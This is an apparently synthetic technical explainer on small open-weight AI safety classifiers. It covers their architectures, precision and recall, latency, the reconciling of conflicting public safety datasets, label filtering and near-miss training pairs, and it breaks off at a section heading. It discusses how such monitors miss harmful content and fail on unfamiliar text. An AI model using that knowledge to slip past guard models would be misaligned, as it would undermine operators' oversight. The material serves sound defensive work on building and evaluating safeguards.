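# Small Open-Weight Safety Classifiers: Training Data, Boundary Cases and Calibrated Scores

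## What a small safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier, or guard model, is an AI model that checks whether the input or output of another AI system breaks a safety policy, the written rules that define a violation. Companies use one alongside a chatbot or coding agent because the main model's safety training is imperfect and people keep finding ways around it. Most guards today are general language models retrained for this one task.

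Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers inside the network that training sets. Many of the best-known guards have 7 to 27 billion parameters. A small guard has about 4 billion or fewer, and a few have under 100 million. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the model's parameters, so anyone can download and run it, whether or not the training data is public. In 2026 several small open-weight guards matched or beat far larger ones on public benchmarks, and their makers credited the training data, which is a plausible explanation but hard to test.

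### Before the main model, after it, or both

A guard can check a user's prompt before the main model receives it. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard built only for this task. The guard returns a verdict, and the surrounding application decides whether to block the prompt, log it, or pass it to a larger model or a person. Stopping a bad prompt early avoids generating an answer, but the guard has to classify the prompt without seeing what the main model would have said.

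The other position is after the main model, where the guard checks the answer with the prompt as context. It usually waits for the complete answer, so if a chatbot shows its text as it writes, the user may already have read the harmful part. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant for this case that checks the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). An application can also check both the prompt and the answer, which means running the guard twice.

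Prompts and responses need separate verdicts because one can be harmful when the other isn't. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. A dangerous request can also get a harmless response, such as a refusal.

Many guards have a third task, detecting refusals, which developers need to find out whether a model turns away people with ordinary questions. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains that a harm label can't replace a refusal label in general, because a harmless response isn't always a refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a good answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a harm label can't tell them apart. *WildGuard* also tested the substitution by counting every response that Llama Guard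 2 judged safe as a refusal. On the paper's test set, Llama Guard 2 scored 90.8 out of 100 for detecting harmful responses but 64.1 for detecting refusals, while a simple detector that matched a list of stock refusal phrases scored 71.0 for refusals.

### Three designs

Whatever the design, the network ends by producing a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A logit can be positive or negative and is meaningful mainly in comparison with the others. The softmax function turns logits into shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

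One design uses an encoder, a network in which each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. The encoder condenses the whole input into a list of numbers, and a small extra layer called a classification head turns that list into logits for a fixed set of answers. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), has one head each for harmful requests, refusals and harmful responses, and generates no text. A head of this kind answers only the questions it was trained on. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) loosens that limit with a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder that takes the names of the labels as input alongside the text. One pass through the network can then cover safety, refusals, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies, and the operator picks which of these to include.

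The second design is a decoder that generates its verdict as text. A decoder, the kind of network behind chatbots, works from left to right and predicts one token after another. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed, if unsafe, by a second line listing the violated categories. HaloGuard outputs one of 75 labels that each combine a verdict with a policy category. The operator can put a policy into the prompt in ordinary language, but each generated token requires another pass through the network. Some guards generate their reasoning before the verdict, which takes much more computation. Na estimates that a 1.24-billion-parameter guard that generates about a hundred tokens of reasoning needs about a hundred times as much computation as LeanGuard. It isn't clear that the reasoning improves the results. When Na trained the same base model on the same examples with and without the reasoning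 text, the average scores were 81.35 and 81.42, respectively.

In the third design, the network is a decoder but nobody asks it to write. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a 3-billion-parameter guard from the French company Mistral that takes a piece of content and a yes/no question about it, such as whether it promotes violence. The network makes a single pass. The software then ignores every possible next token except "yes" and "no" and applies softmax to those two logits:

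score = *e*^(yes logit) / (*e*^(yes logit) + *e*^(no logit))

If the logit for "yes" is 2.0 and the logit for "no" is 0.5, then *e*^2.0 is about 7.39, *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. By default, Shieldstral counts a score of 0.5 or higher as a violation. A score of 0.82 may not mean an 82% chance of a violation. The same method can detect refusals, using the yes/no question "Does the assistant refuse?"

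The second and third designs overlap in practice, since one could take a score from the probability of Llama Guard's first token, as Inan and colleagues noted. By October 2026 the third design had a name, "decision models". Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) use it in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* for guards that return scores for predefined answers instead of writing text. Their example, the 1.7-billion-parameter PolicyLM, scores several categories of a supplied policy in one pass.

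### Why anyone wants a small one

A guard runs on every request, including the vast majority that are harmless. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) points out that a large guard adds at least one pass through a large language model to each request it checks. This extra pass delays the response and raises the operator's costs.

A guard's delay depends on how much it writes as well as on its size. Zaratiana and colleagues timed several guards on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, with inputs of 64 tokens. Their own encoder took 26 milliseconds. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which writes a single Yes or No, took 85. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which writes a few structured lines, took 426, five times as long as a model with over three times its parameters. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was barely faster, at 421. These are a competitor's measurements, and the figures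 for the 4-billion model look a little odd, because it handled about 2.3 items per second at every batch size while the 8-billion model reached 19. But the general pattern is what we would expect from how these models work, with the length of the output mattering more than the size of the model on short inputs. Size matters more on longer inputs, and at 1,024 tokens ShieldGemma took 314 milliseconds and the encoder 73.

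Memory depends much more directly on size. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes before it has processed anything, and a 3-billion-parameter model takes up 6. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the requirement as a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. Stepanov and Smechov report a median delay under 10 milliseconds for the smallest of their Opir models. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that a compact encoder on one A100 handles 193.6 requests per second, or almost 17 million a day if sustained, with 99% of requests done within 900 milliseconds.

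Cheap checks also let a team review more content. Ponak and colleagues warn that a platform can review only a fraction of its content if its guard is too slow or too expensive, and live chat has long relied on fixed classifiers because models that write their answers take seconds per check. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), the launch post for another open-weight guard, argues that safety teams often handle very sensitive material under strict compliance rules and can't always send it to someone else's servers. Zentropi has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells guards that customers can host themselves, but the argument is sound. A small model makes self-hosting affordable, and Na has in mind devices such as robots, where the guard has to fit on the machine itself.

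### Counting the errors

A safety classifier can err by missing a harmful item or by flagging a harmless one. Suppose it classifies 1,000 items, of which 200 are harmful and 800 harmless. It flags 180 of the harmful items and misses 20. It also raises 40 false alarms and passes the other 760 harmless items. The standard measures are all calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | What it asks | Calculation | Result |
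|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the items the guard flags, what share is harmful? | 180 / (180 + 40) | 81.8% |
| Recall | Of the harmful items, what share does it catch? | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 2 × 180 / (2 × 180 + 40 + 20) | 85.7% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Of the harmless items, what share does it flag? | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Of the harmful items, what share does it miss? | 20 / 200 | 10% |

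Recall and FNR always add up to 100%, so either one can be calculated from the other. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, used because it stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a useless guard that flags all 1,000 items has 100% recall and 20% precision. The ordinary average of those is 60%, while F1 is 33%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94% in this example, but a guard that flags nothing would still get 80%. Astroware's engineers also argue that a guard is no use if it catches all harm but blocks ordinary users, or if it never blocks them but misses the harm. They therefore report precision, recall, F1, FPR and FNR together.

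Most guard benchmarks lead with F1, but F1 depends on how common harmful items are in the test. The same guard, with its FPR of 5% and FNR of 10%, has an F1 of 92% if half the items are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, which may be closer to ordinary traffic, then 10,000 items contain 100 harmful ones. The guard catches 90 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so precision falls to 15% and F1 to 26%. A high F1 on a benchmark rich in harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a team will face in production, and FPR is a better one.

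### From Llama Guard to the small models of 2026

Before 2023, developers who wanted to filter a chatbot mostly had tools built for social media and other online content, such as Google's Perspective API. Inan and colleagues at Meta argued that these tools were poorly suited to guarding chatbots because they enforced fixed policies, were available only as online services, and ran on small models. Their own classifier, Llama Guard, released in December 2023, used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest of three sizes, which they chose largely to keep costs down.

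The Allen Institute for AI and its university partners released WildGuard in June 2024, with refusal detection and 92,000 labelled examples. A month later, *ShieldGemma* (2024) gave the first strong hint that size might not matter much. A team at Google trained guards of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters by the same recipe. Their F1 scores were 82.5, 82.8 and 83.0 on the team's own test prompts, and 70.4, 69.4 and 72.9 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with a chatbot. The largest model had more than thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest, but scored only half a point higher on the first test and two and a half points higher on the second.

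Qwen (2025), the model group at the Chinese company Alibaba, announced Qwen3Guard in September 2025 in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It added a "controversial" label for content that some policies forbid and others allow, which an operator can treat as either unsafe or safe. When the better setting is chosen separately for each of seven English prompt benchmarks, the 0.6-billion version averages 88.1, ahead of every older guard in the Qwen Team's table, including several more than ten times its size. With either setting fixed across all seven, the same table gives an average of about 84.7, which is still high for a model that small but below the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard (85.8) and PolyGuard (87.0).

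Several small guards came out in 2026: GLiGuard and Opir in May, LeanGuard in June, HaloGuard (0.8 and 4 billion parameters) in July, Shieldstral in August and PolicyLM in October. Mistral wrote that "a small model can beat much larger ones if the data is right." Astroware's engineers call data quality the most important factor, and Zaratiana and colleagues rank data quality, training strategy and specialization above scale alone.

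Comparing Llama Guard with Shieldstral can't establish that well-chosen data makes up for having fewer parameters, because other things changed too. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for Llama Guard and set aside a quarter of them for testing, while Shieldstral used about 54.1 million samples. When Shieldstral, the newer and smaller model, scores higher, the reason could be better-chosen data, far more data, or a better starting point, since a base model from 2025 or 2026 has had much better general training than Llama 2. Na declines to credit LeanGuard's design for its scores for a similar reason, because its encoder is newer than the models it competes with.

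Na also raises the possibility that current guard benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to improve scores. They may also be too easy for larger models to score higher. ShieldGemma's three sizes were trained on the same data, so better data for the smallest model can't explain their near-tie, but an easy test would produce the same result. Attributing a result to the data requires an experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only the training data.

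## Combining public safety datasets that disagree

Teams that build guards often use the same few public datasets, including WildGuard's training set, Aegis (human-labelled conversations with language models) and BeaverTails (labelled chatbot answers). Different teams made these datasets with different policies in mind, so the same sentence can be labelled a violation in one and harmless in another. Combining them all produces a large training set with contradictory labels.

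### Four ways for datasets to disagree

The most visible difference is in the categories. Some datasets only distinguish safe from unsafe, while others have a dozen or more kinds of harm and draw the lines between them in different places. WildGuard has a category for violence and physical harm, but BeaverTails groups violence with aiding and abetting. Companies also add their own categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 for the games platform Roblox, including profanity, spam and directing users off the platform. A dataset without a spam category normally labels spam as safe, and a model trained on that label learns to classify spam as safe everywhere.

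Datasets also differ in what they label. ToxicChat labels the user's prompt, BeaverTails labels the answer, and WildGuard labels each separately. A rude question with a polite answer is therefore correctly labeled unsafe in ToxicChat and safe in BeaverTails.

Differences in strictness are harder to see, because two datasets can use the same category names and still treat borderline content differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives WildGuard an F1 of 89.4 on Aegis and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 70.3. On OpenAI Moderation, a dataset of prompts with broad labels such as hate and violence, the order reverses, with WildGuard at 72.1 and ShieldGemma at 82.1. These scores don't show which guard is better overall, because they depend on how strict each dataset is. WildGuard's policy is close to the strict policy of Aegis, so it flags too much by the more permissive standard of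 OpenAI Moderation.

Finally, some labels are wrong. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) audited the public text and image data they had collected and found many labels that seemed to come from keyword tagging, without regard for context. No sensible policy would call a text a violation because of one word. But it's often hard to tell an error from a strict policy. An "unsafe" label on a mildly rude joke could be either, and this ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in combining datasets.

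### What a model learns from contradictory labels

Suppose that the same rude joke appears 100 times in the training data. Sixty copies come from a strict dataset that labels it unsafe, and 40 come from a lenient dataset that labels it safe. Guards usually train on cross-entropy loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives the joke a score of *p*, its average penalty is

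loss = −0.6 ln(*p*) − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/*p* + 0.4/(1 − *p*), which equals zero when *p* is 0.6. The loss is 0.673 at that score, compared with 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.984 at 0.9, so training pushes the model towards 0.6.

A score of 0.6 reflects only how much data came from each dataset, not how harmful the joke is. If the team adds another 40 copies from the lenient dataset, 60 of 140 copies have the unsafe label and the best score drops to 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from violation to harmless, even though neither policy has changed.

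The contradiction disappears if the input also contains the convention that applies. In symbols, with *c* for the convention, a model that sees only the text has to learn an average:

P(unsafe | text) = P(strict | text) × P(unsafe | text, strict) + P(lenient | text) × P(unsafe | text, lenient)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0. A model that also sees *c* can learn the two conditional probabilities separately. It can score the joke close to 1 under the strict convention and close to 0 under the lenient one, so the loss can fall almost to zero. The dataset's name would be enough for training, but it would be useless to an operator with their own policy. The operator could at least adapt a description in ordinary language.

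Real datasets rarely contain exact duplicates, but a model generalizes between similar texts, so it still averages their conflicting labels, though less exactly. A model may also learn to infer from a text's style which dataset's labeling convention to apply. If the prompts in one dataset are short and full of typos, the model could apply that dataset's rules to any short text full of typos.

Describing each dataset's labeling convention in the prompt doesn't fix labeling errors. If 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong at random, the best score for an obvious violation is 0.95, which does little damage. Systematic errors are worse because the model learns them as part of the dataset's convention. For example, if annotators marked every text containing "kill" as unsafe, describing the convention in the prompt only helps the model learn that mistake.

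### Relabelling everything under one policy

The most direct remedy is to discard the old labels and relabel the data. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, did this for GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 items from nine datasets. They aligned the overlapping categories, which left 19, then merged those that often occurred together, leaving 15. Three commercial models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) labelled every item. The team accepted a label only if all three models gave the same verdict and categories, as they did for 20,133 items. Human annotators labelled the remaining 12,327 (38%), using the category definitions and a set of standard examples.

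That 38% overstates the disagreement about safety, because it includes items that all three models judged unsafe but put in different categories. The models could easily differ in this way, since 35% of the unsafe items ended up in more than one category. The procedure is weaker for the 62% of items on which the models agreed. Annotators decided only the disputed items, so a mistake that all three models shared would probably have survived. Mo and colleagues therefore overstate the human role when they call the whole benchmark human-annotated.

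Training on the unified labels raised the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's accuracy from 66.5% to 87.4% on held-out items from the same sources, and the 8-billion version's from 76.1% to 89.0%. Part of the gain must come from learning the new policy, since the original models were marked wrong wherever their own policy differed from GuardZoo's. Part of it probably comes from training on examples from the same sources as the test items.

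A second test suggests that classifiers do better on data from sources they were trained on. Mo and colleagues kept two sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, out of the training data. All the labels followed the same 15 categories, so conflicting policies should no longer have been a problem. Yet the F1 of the retrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.3 to 36.9, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 fell from 90.5 to 66.1.

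Much of the drop in F1 on the two held-out sources occurs because fewer of their items are unsafe, and F1 falls as harmful items become rarer. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that between 15% and 24% of the items in these sources are unsafe, compared with almost 60% in the others. Llama Guard 3's F1 would have dropped to around 60 to 70 even with the same error rates as before. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did fail, since the same figures imply that it caught at most about 35% of the unsafe items in the new sources. Consistent labels remove one cause of error, but a guard can still do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

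Mo and colleagues argue that a single model has difficulty applying so many different boundaries, and they propose a system that sends each item to specialized guards. Their results support this only mildly. Averaged over the 15 categories, the best version of their system has an F1 of 71.0 on the familiar sources, compared with 70.5 for the best single model, which was trained on the same labels. One model seems to work fairly well once the labels are consistent.

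A cheaper way to relabel data is to use one strong model as the teacher. Avinash and colleagues at FutureAGI used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel data on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). For each item, the teacher wrote its reasoning, a short explanation and a proposed label. Its labels differed from 20.9% of the original labels on 48,218 texts and 20.3% of those on 17,004 images.

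The teacher relabeled 9,738 texts from violation to harmless and only 341 the other way. Avinash and colleagues interpret this as correcting false alarms left by keyword tagging, and they checked samples of the changes by hand over several rounds. But a teacher with a more lenient policy than the original annotators would produce the same imbalance. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to judge a sample of the relabeled texts against each dataset's own policy, without seeing either label.

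The team was more careful with images. It kept every original violation label, even though the teacher labeled 2,104 of those images harmless, and only accepted changes from harmless to violation. That is reasonable if a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, but the text and image labels now follow rules of different strictness. The 48,218 texts also include the 8,527 in the test set, so Protect's published scores partly measure agreement with its own teacher. The team left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the comparison because it was that teacher.

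Relabelling makes most sense for a guard that will enforce a single policy. The result is easy to explain and one rule covers every item, but the data no longer shows how policies differ, so a new policy means relabelling again.

### Describing each dataset's policy in the prompt

The alternative is to keep the original labels and tell the model which rules produced them. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained guards on 19 taxonomies with a total of 167 policies. Each training prompt contained policies from the item's own dataset. The team often showed only a sample of these policies, always including the correct category, and sometimes added "others" as an option. This made it harder for the model to memorize a list and ignore the policies in the prompt.

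One of their comparisons comes close to isolating the effect. They took RSafe, an earlier method with a fixed list of policies in its prompt, and trained it on their own data. Then they trained it again the same way, but replaced the fixed list with each dataset's policies. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the accuracy of the safe/unsafe verdicts rose from 84.2% to 85.5% on four test sets with familiar policies, and from 91.6% to 92.8% on four with unfamiliar ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.4 and 1.2 points.

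These improvements are small, and accuracy on BeaverTails fell for both models. The gain was much larger on OpenAI Moderation, where accuracy rose from about 79% to 85% with the smaller model and to 83% with the larger. The theory predicts a gain here, because a guard trained mainly on stricter data needs some indication that this dataset is permissive. Accuracy at naming the violated category more than doubled, but the new prompt also explicitly asked for a category, which probably explains a good part of the increase. The experiment by Li and colleagues supports putting the policy in the prompt, though its models were about twice the size of the largest small guards.

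Nandwana and colleagues made the same choice for Roblox Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than 384,000 examples. They kept each public dataset's labels and categories because a shared taxonomy would have lost some of what the annotators meant, and because the variety exposes the model to more definitions. They also argue that one policy can't serve everyone. For example, content about dating may be fine in a product for adults but unacceptable in one for children.

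Shieldstral takes this approach furthest among the small guards. In the *Shieldstral* paper, every training sample starts with an instruction that describes the task and how strict to be, followed by a yes/no question (the query) and the content to judge (the document). The target is a single word, "yes" or "no".

To get the public datasets into this form, Mistral's team wrote a separate processor for each one, a piece of software based on the dataset's own description. The processor determines how to read the labels, how to map the categories to questions, and which instructions suit the data. It also sets one of three levels of strictness:

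- Strict instructions go with data such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), where the harm may be subtle.
- Moderate instructions go with general safety data, hate speech and toxicity.
- Lenient instructions go with dialogue moderation and data about the quality of responses, where only clear harm should count.

In an invented example of a mild request, a user asks a chatbot to write a rude poem about their boss, "who is an idiot". One dataset of adversarial prompts labels the request unsafe. A toxicity dataset tags it only as "insult". A dialogue dataset labels the chatbot's reply, a gently teasing poem, as acceptable. After conversion, the three datasets yield at least four samples.

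| Source and original label | Instruction | Query | Document | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts: "unsafe" | Apply a strict standard and flag borderline cases | Is this content harmful? | The request | yes |
| Toxicity: "insult" | Apply a moderate standard | Does this message insult someone? | The request | yes |
| Toxicity: no "threat" tag | Apply a moderate standard | Does this message threaten violence? | The request | no |
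| Dialogue: "acceptable" | Flag only replies that are clearly harmful | Is the assistant's reply harmful? | The request and the reply | no |

No two rows in the table conflict, although the labels "unsafe", "insult" and "acceptable" seem to disagree in the original files. Each target is the answer to a different question. The query accounts for differences in category, the document and query together account for differences in what the annotators labelled, and the instruction accounts for differences in strictness.

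The team also varied the wording and layout of the samples. A language model wrote paraphrases of the instructions, and the software selects one at random for each sample. Queries also have several phrasings. Samples that contain both a prompt and a response use one of several families of layout, such as square brackets, XML-style tags or plain labels. Without this variety, a guard could depend on one phrase or delimiter and fail when an operator writes the policy differently.

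Public text datasets supplied 45.2 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million samples. Another 4.5 million include images, and the remaining 4.4 million contain text that a language model rewrote to create difficult contrasts between categories. Each sample is one question about one document, so a single text can produce many samples. The team also repeated the samples with a "yes" target, with new wording each time, because "no" samples are much easier to make. There are therefore fewer than 54.1 million distinct texts, perhaps far fewer.

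When an image comes with text, the processors label the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe, counting the combination as unsafe if either part is unsafe on its own. This rule mislabels as safe any pair that is harmful only in combination, such as an innocent photograph with a caption that turns it into an insult.

Some of the extra "no" samples may be wrong. The team made many of them by taking content that violates one category and asking about another it isn't tagged with. This assumes that the content doesn't violate the untagged category. In GuardZoo, about a third of the unsafe items violated more than one category, so a dataset that records only each item's main category would produce some false "no" targets.

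Strictness has the least evidence behind it of any part of the design. A processor sets the level for a whole dataset, so strict instructions mostly appear with jailbreaks and lenient ones with ordinary dialogue. Shieldstral could reduce its loss by learning that jailbreak-like text is usually a violation, without learning that "strict" means "flag more". Examples that pair the same text with both instructions and opposite targets would teach this most clearly, but the data contains them only where datasets happen to overlap. The published experiments don't score the same borderline items under strict and lenient instructions, which would show how far the scores move.

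### What a label filter removes

Shieldstral keeps the original labels, so Mistral's team tried to remove false positives and false negatives by filtering the public training data. They had an open-source language model classify each sample and dropped those where its answer differed from the label, either on safe versus unsafe or on the category.

A small calculation shows how this can work well and still cause problems. Suppose a dataset has 900 clear items and 100 borderline ones, and that 5% of the clear items and 20% of the borderline items are mislabeled, for a total of 65 errors. Assume also that the checking model is always right about clear items and right about 70% of borderline ones, and that its errors are independent of the annotators' errors.

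| | Clear items | Borderline items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels kept | 855 | 56 |
| Correct labels dropped | 0 | 24 |
| Wrong labels kept | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong labels dropped | 45 | 14 |

The filter removes 59 of the 65 errors, and the share of wrong labels falls from 6.5% to 0.7%. But it also removes 38% of the borderline items, most of which had correct labels. Borderline items are the most useful for training a guard, because a model can usually get the clear ones right anyway.

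The filter also keeps only labels that match the checking model's, so on items where annotators could reasonably disagree, it favors the checking model's policy. This undermines the strictness instructions. If a strict dataset labels mild insults as violations and the checking model labels them harmless, the filter deletes the samples that would have taught Shieldstral what "strict" means. Giving the checking model each dataset's policy would reduce the problem, but the *Shieldstral* paper doesn't specify whether the team did so. It also doesn't report how many samples the filter dropped or how the guard performs without the filter.

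*SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter for a 2-billion-parameter guard from Samsung SDS. A 70-billion-parameter model relabelled about 500,000 items according to the team's own taxonomy, and the team excluded those where the new label contradicted the old one. The final dataset had 400,000 items, but the filter may have removed more than 100,000, because the team also generated new responses after this step. The team wanted to avoid conflicting policies as well as errors. This is a more defensible use of the method, because SGuard is trained on only one policy and doesn't need the samples that disagree with it.

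For a guard that should learn several policies, the share of each dataset that the filter removes would be a useful warning sign. If the filter removes 5% of most datasets and 30% of the strictest one, it is probably overriding that dataset's policy. People could then read a sample of the removed items and decide which were errors. Mistral's image pipeline has a partial safeguard. A separate model scores how well each image matches its question, and the team set the cut-offs to keep rare violations more readily than plentiful harmless images.

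### Keeping the dispute as a label

In GuardZoo, people decided the label when the three models disagreed. Where a model disagreed with an existing label, Protect usually overwrote the label and Shieldstral deleted the sample. Qwen3Guard kept disputed items and labeled them "controversial". It had few natural examples of this class, so it needed a way to find them in its 1.19 million training items.

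The Qwen Team first trained a model on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. When it doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, the new model passed some borderline items that the first had flagged. An item whose verdict depends on the mix of training data can be considered borderline, so the team used such changes to find more of them. It split the data into two halves and trained some models on the first half with extra safe examples and others with extra unsafe examples. Both groups then labelled the second half, and the team marked an item as controversial where the permissive and strict predictions conflicted. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so no model labelled the data it had trained on.

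The report states that adding more safe examples produced the strict model, which is the opposite of what the team had just observed. This is probably a naming error, and it doesn't affect the method, since only the disagreement matters.

The new label helped most on the datasets with unusual policies. The following are F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on prompts.

| Dataset | No controversial label | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
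|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The right setting adds about 5 to 10 points on these datasets, and the wrong one subtracts between 2 and 11. The label therefore helps an operator who knows which policy applies, but someone who has to guess could easily end up worse off. The two settings differ by at most 7 points on response benchmarks, compared with almost 16 on prompt benchmarks. The Qwen Team suggests that this is because some dataset makers let a borderline prompt through and rely on the chatbot to answer it safely, while others want to block it. That disagreement no longer applies once there is a response to judge.

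The "controversial" label marks items on which a model's verdict flips easily, which may not be the items on which reasonable people disagree. A badly translated or unusual text could flip too. If all the training data followed one side of a real dispute, both models would agree and the item would not be labeled controversial. The label also doesn't distinguish between kinds of dispute. Qwen3Guard names a harm category as well, so an operator could be strict about drugs and lenient about insults, but not strict about only some insults.

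The same report includes a rare measurement of how much correcting labels helps. After creating the controversial class, the team used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to correct labels across the dataset. Average F1 on prompts rose by 0.5 points with controversial items counted as unsafe and by 1.1 with them counted as safe. On responses, the gains were 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. These gains are small compared with the swings in the table, so for this guard, at least, the mismatch between policies mattered more than the label errors the teacher could fix.

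### Writing the policy before the data

Astroware's engineers avoided most of the work of reconciling datasets by generating their own corpus. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how they first wrote a policy, which they call a constitution, in 46 files. Of these, 29 describe harmful areas, and the other 17 cover ordinary topics such as programming, health and daily life. The files contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, and language models then wrote prompts for each subcategory.

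For a harmful subcategory, the files list the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. The files also specify how the prompts should vary, for instance between direct requests and role-play, or between an overview and step-by-step detail. The finished corpus has 1,259,451 records, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a policy boundary, and 17% are everyday requests.

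HaloGuard's training still uses public datasets, mainly as examples of style. Prompts written by a language model tend to be tidy and explicit, and a guard trained on them may learn to recognize that tidiness. The engineers therefore gave the generator real prompts to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary, including 49,550 records from WildGuard and 30,006 from the second version of Aegis. Some imported records also serve as difficult harmless examples, but imported labels don't change which content is harmful under HaloGuard's policy.

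This approach is attractive because every label goes back to a written rule. When the guard makes mistakes, the engineers can see which subcategory they fall into and generate more data for it. They also treat repeated problems in the data as evidence about the policy. If the prompts meant to be harmless for one file keep including usable instructions for causing harm, they conclude that the file or its generation prompt is badly specified. A collection of public datasets usually has no such rule to fix.

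A written rule still doesn't guarantee a correct label. A language model has to interpret the policy when it writes each prompt, and another model checks many of the results and rewrites those that seem to have drifted. The corpus therefore depends on both models' judgement, much as the output of Shieldstral's filter depends on its checking model's, although Astroware's checker has an explicit policy to apply.

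Writing a policy from scratch also builds one company's decisions into the guard. HaloGuard's harmful areas include politically sensitive content and regulated professional advice, which many operators would want to allow in some form. Because the output names a category, an operator can ignore all the flags for professional advice. Changing what counts as harmful within that category would require new data and more training, whereas a Shieldstral user can try a different question. Public benchmarks also still use their own policies, so a prompt that HaloGuard classifies correctly by its own rules can count as an error at test time.

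## Writing near-miss examples at the policy boundary

A safety classifier can train on a clear policy and correct labels and still learn the wrong rule. Most prompts about arson or malware in a safety dataset are harmful, because people collected them as examples of harm, so a classifier can get nearly all of them right by flagging any mention of those topics. It will then also flag legitimate questions from fire investigators and security analysts. The usual remedy is to train on near-miss pairs, in which the two examples differ in one decisive detail and have opposite labels. A classifier that relies only on what the two share will give them the same label and get one wrong.

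### How a classifier comes to rely on alarming words

Suppose 1,000 training prompts contain the word "accelerant" (a substance that makes a fire spread), and 980 of them are harmful. A model could give all 1,000 a score of 0.98 based on the word alone. Its average cross-entropy loss would be only 0.098, leaving little to gain from using the rest of the prompt. Adding 960 harmless prompts that contain the same word makes the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts equal. The best score based on the word alone is then 0.5, with a loss of 0.693, so the model has to use the rest of the prompt to do better.

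*When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a social-bias detector that a team at IBM built by training a 110-million-parameter encoder on four public datasets. The detector raised far too many false alarms. The team first blamed the long, evasive answers that chatbots give, which looked nothing like the training data. But many of the flagged answers were sentences that began "It is not accurate to say that" and went on to state a stereotype. The detector couldn't tell using a stereotype from mentioning one, a difference philosophers call the use-mention distinction.

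To measure the problem, the team assembled 5,198 pairs, each containing a hateful statement and a reply that countered it. The detector flagged 82.4% of the replies and missed 5.0% of the hateful statements. The team then had a language model write pairs of biased and unbiased statements about the same group, covering about 50 kinds of bias, and kept just over 300,000 distinct texts. The same encoder, trained only on these texts, flagged 36.6% of the replies and missed 4.1% of the hateful statements. Training on only about 1,000 of the generated texts still cut false alarms to 43.3%, though misses rose to 9.4%.

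This is good evidence that the choice of training examples matters, since the encoder stayed the same. It doesn't show that the pairing helped, because the generated texts replaced the original datasets. Some of the pairs don't contain a mention of the hateful statement. One pairs "Pagans are superficial and materialistic" with a statement that pagans have different values and priorities, which never refers to the insult. The detector may have learned only that measured sentences are harmless, which would help because replies to hate speech tend to be measured too. It still flagged more than a third of those replies. The original Llama Guard, with 7 billion parameters, flagged 9.3% of them and missed 5.4% of the hateful statements.

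### Small edits that flip a label

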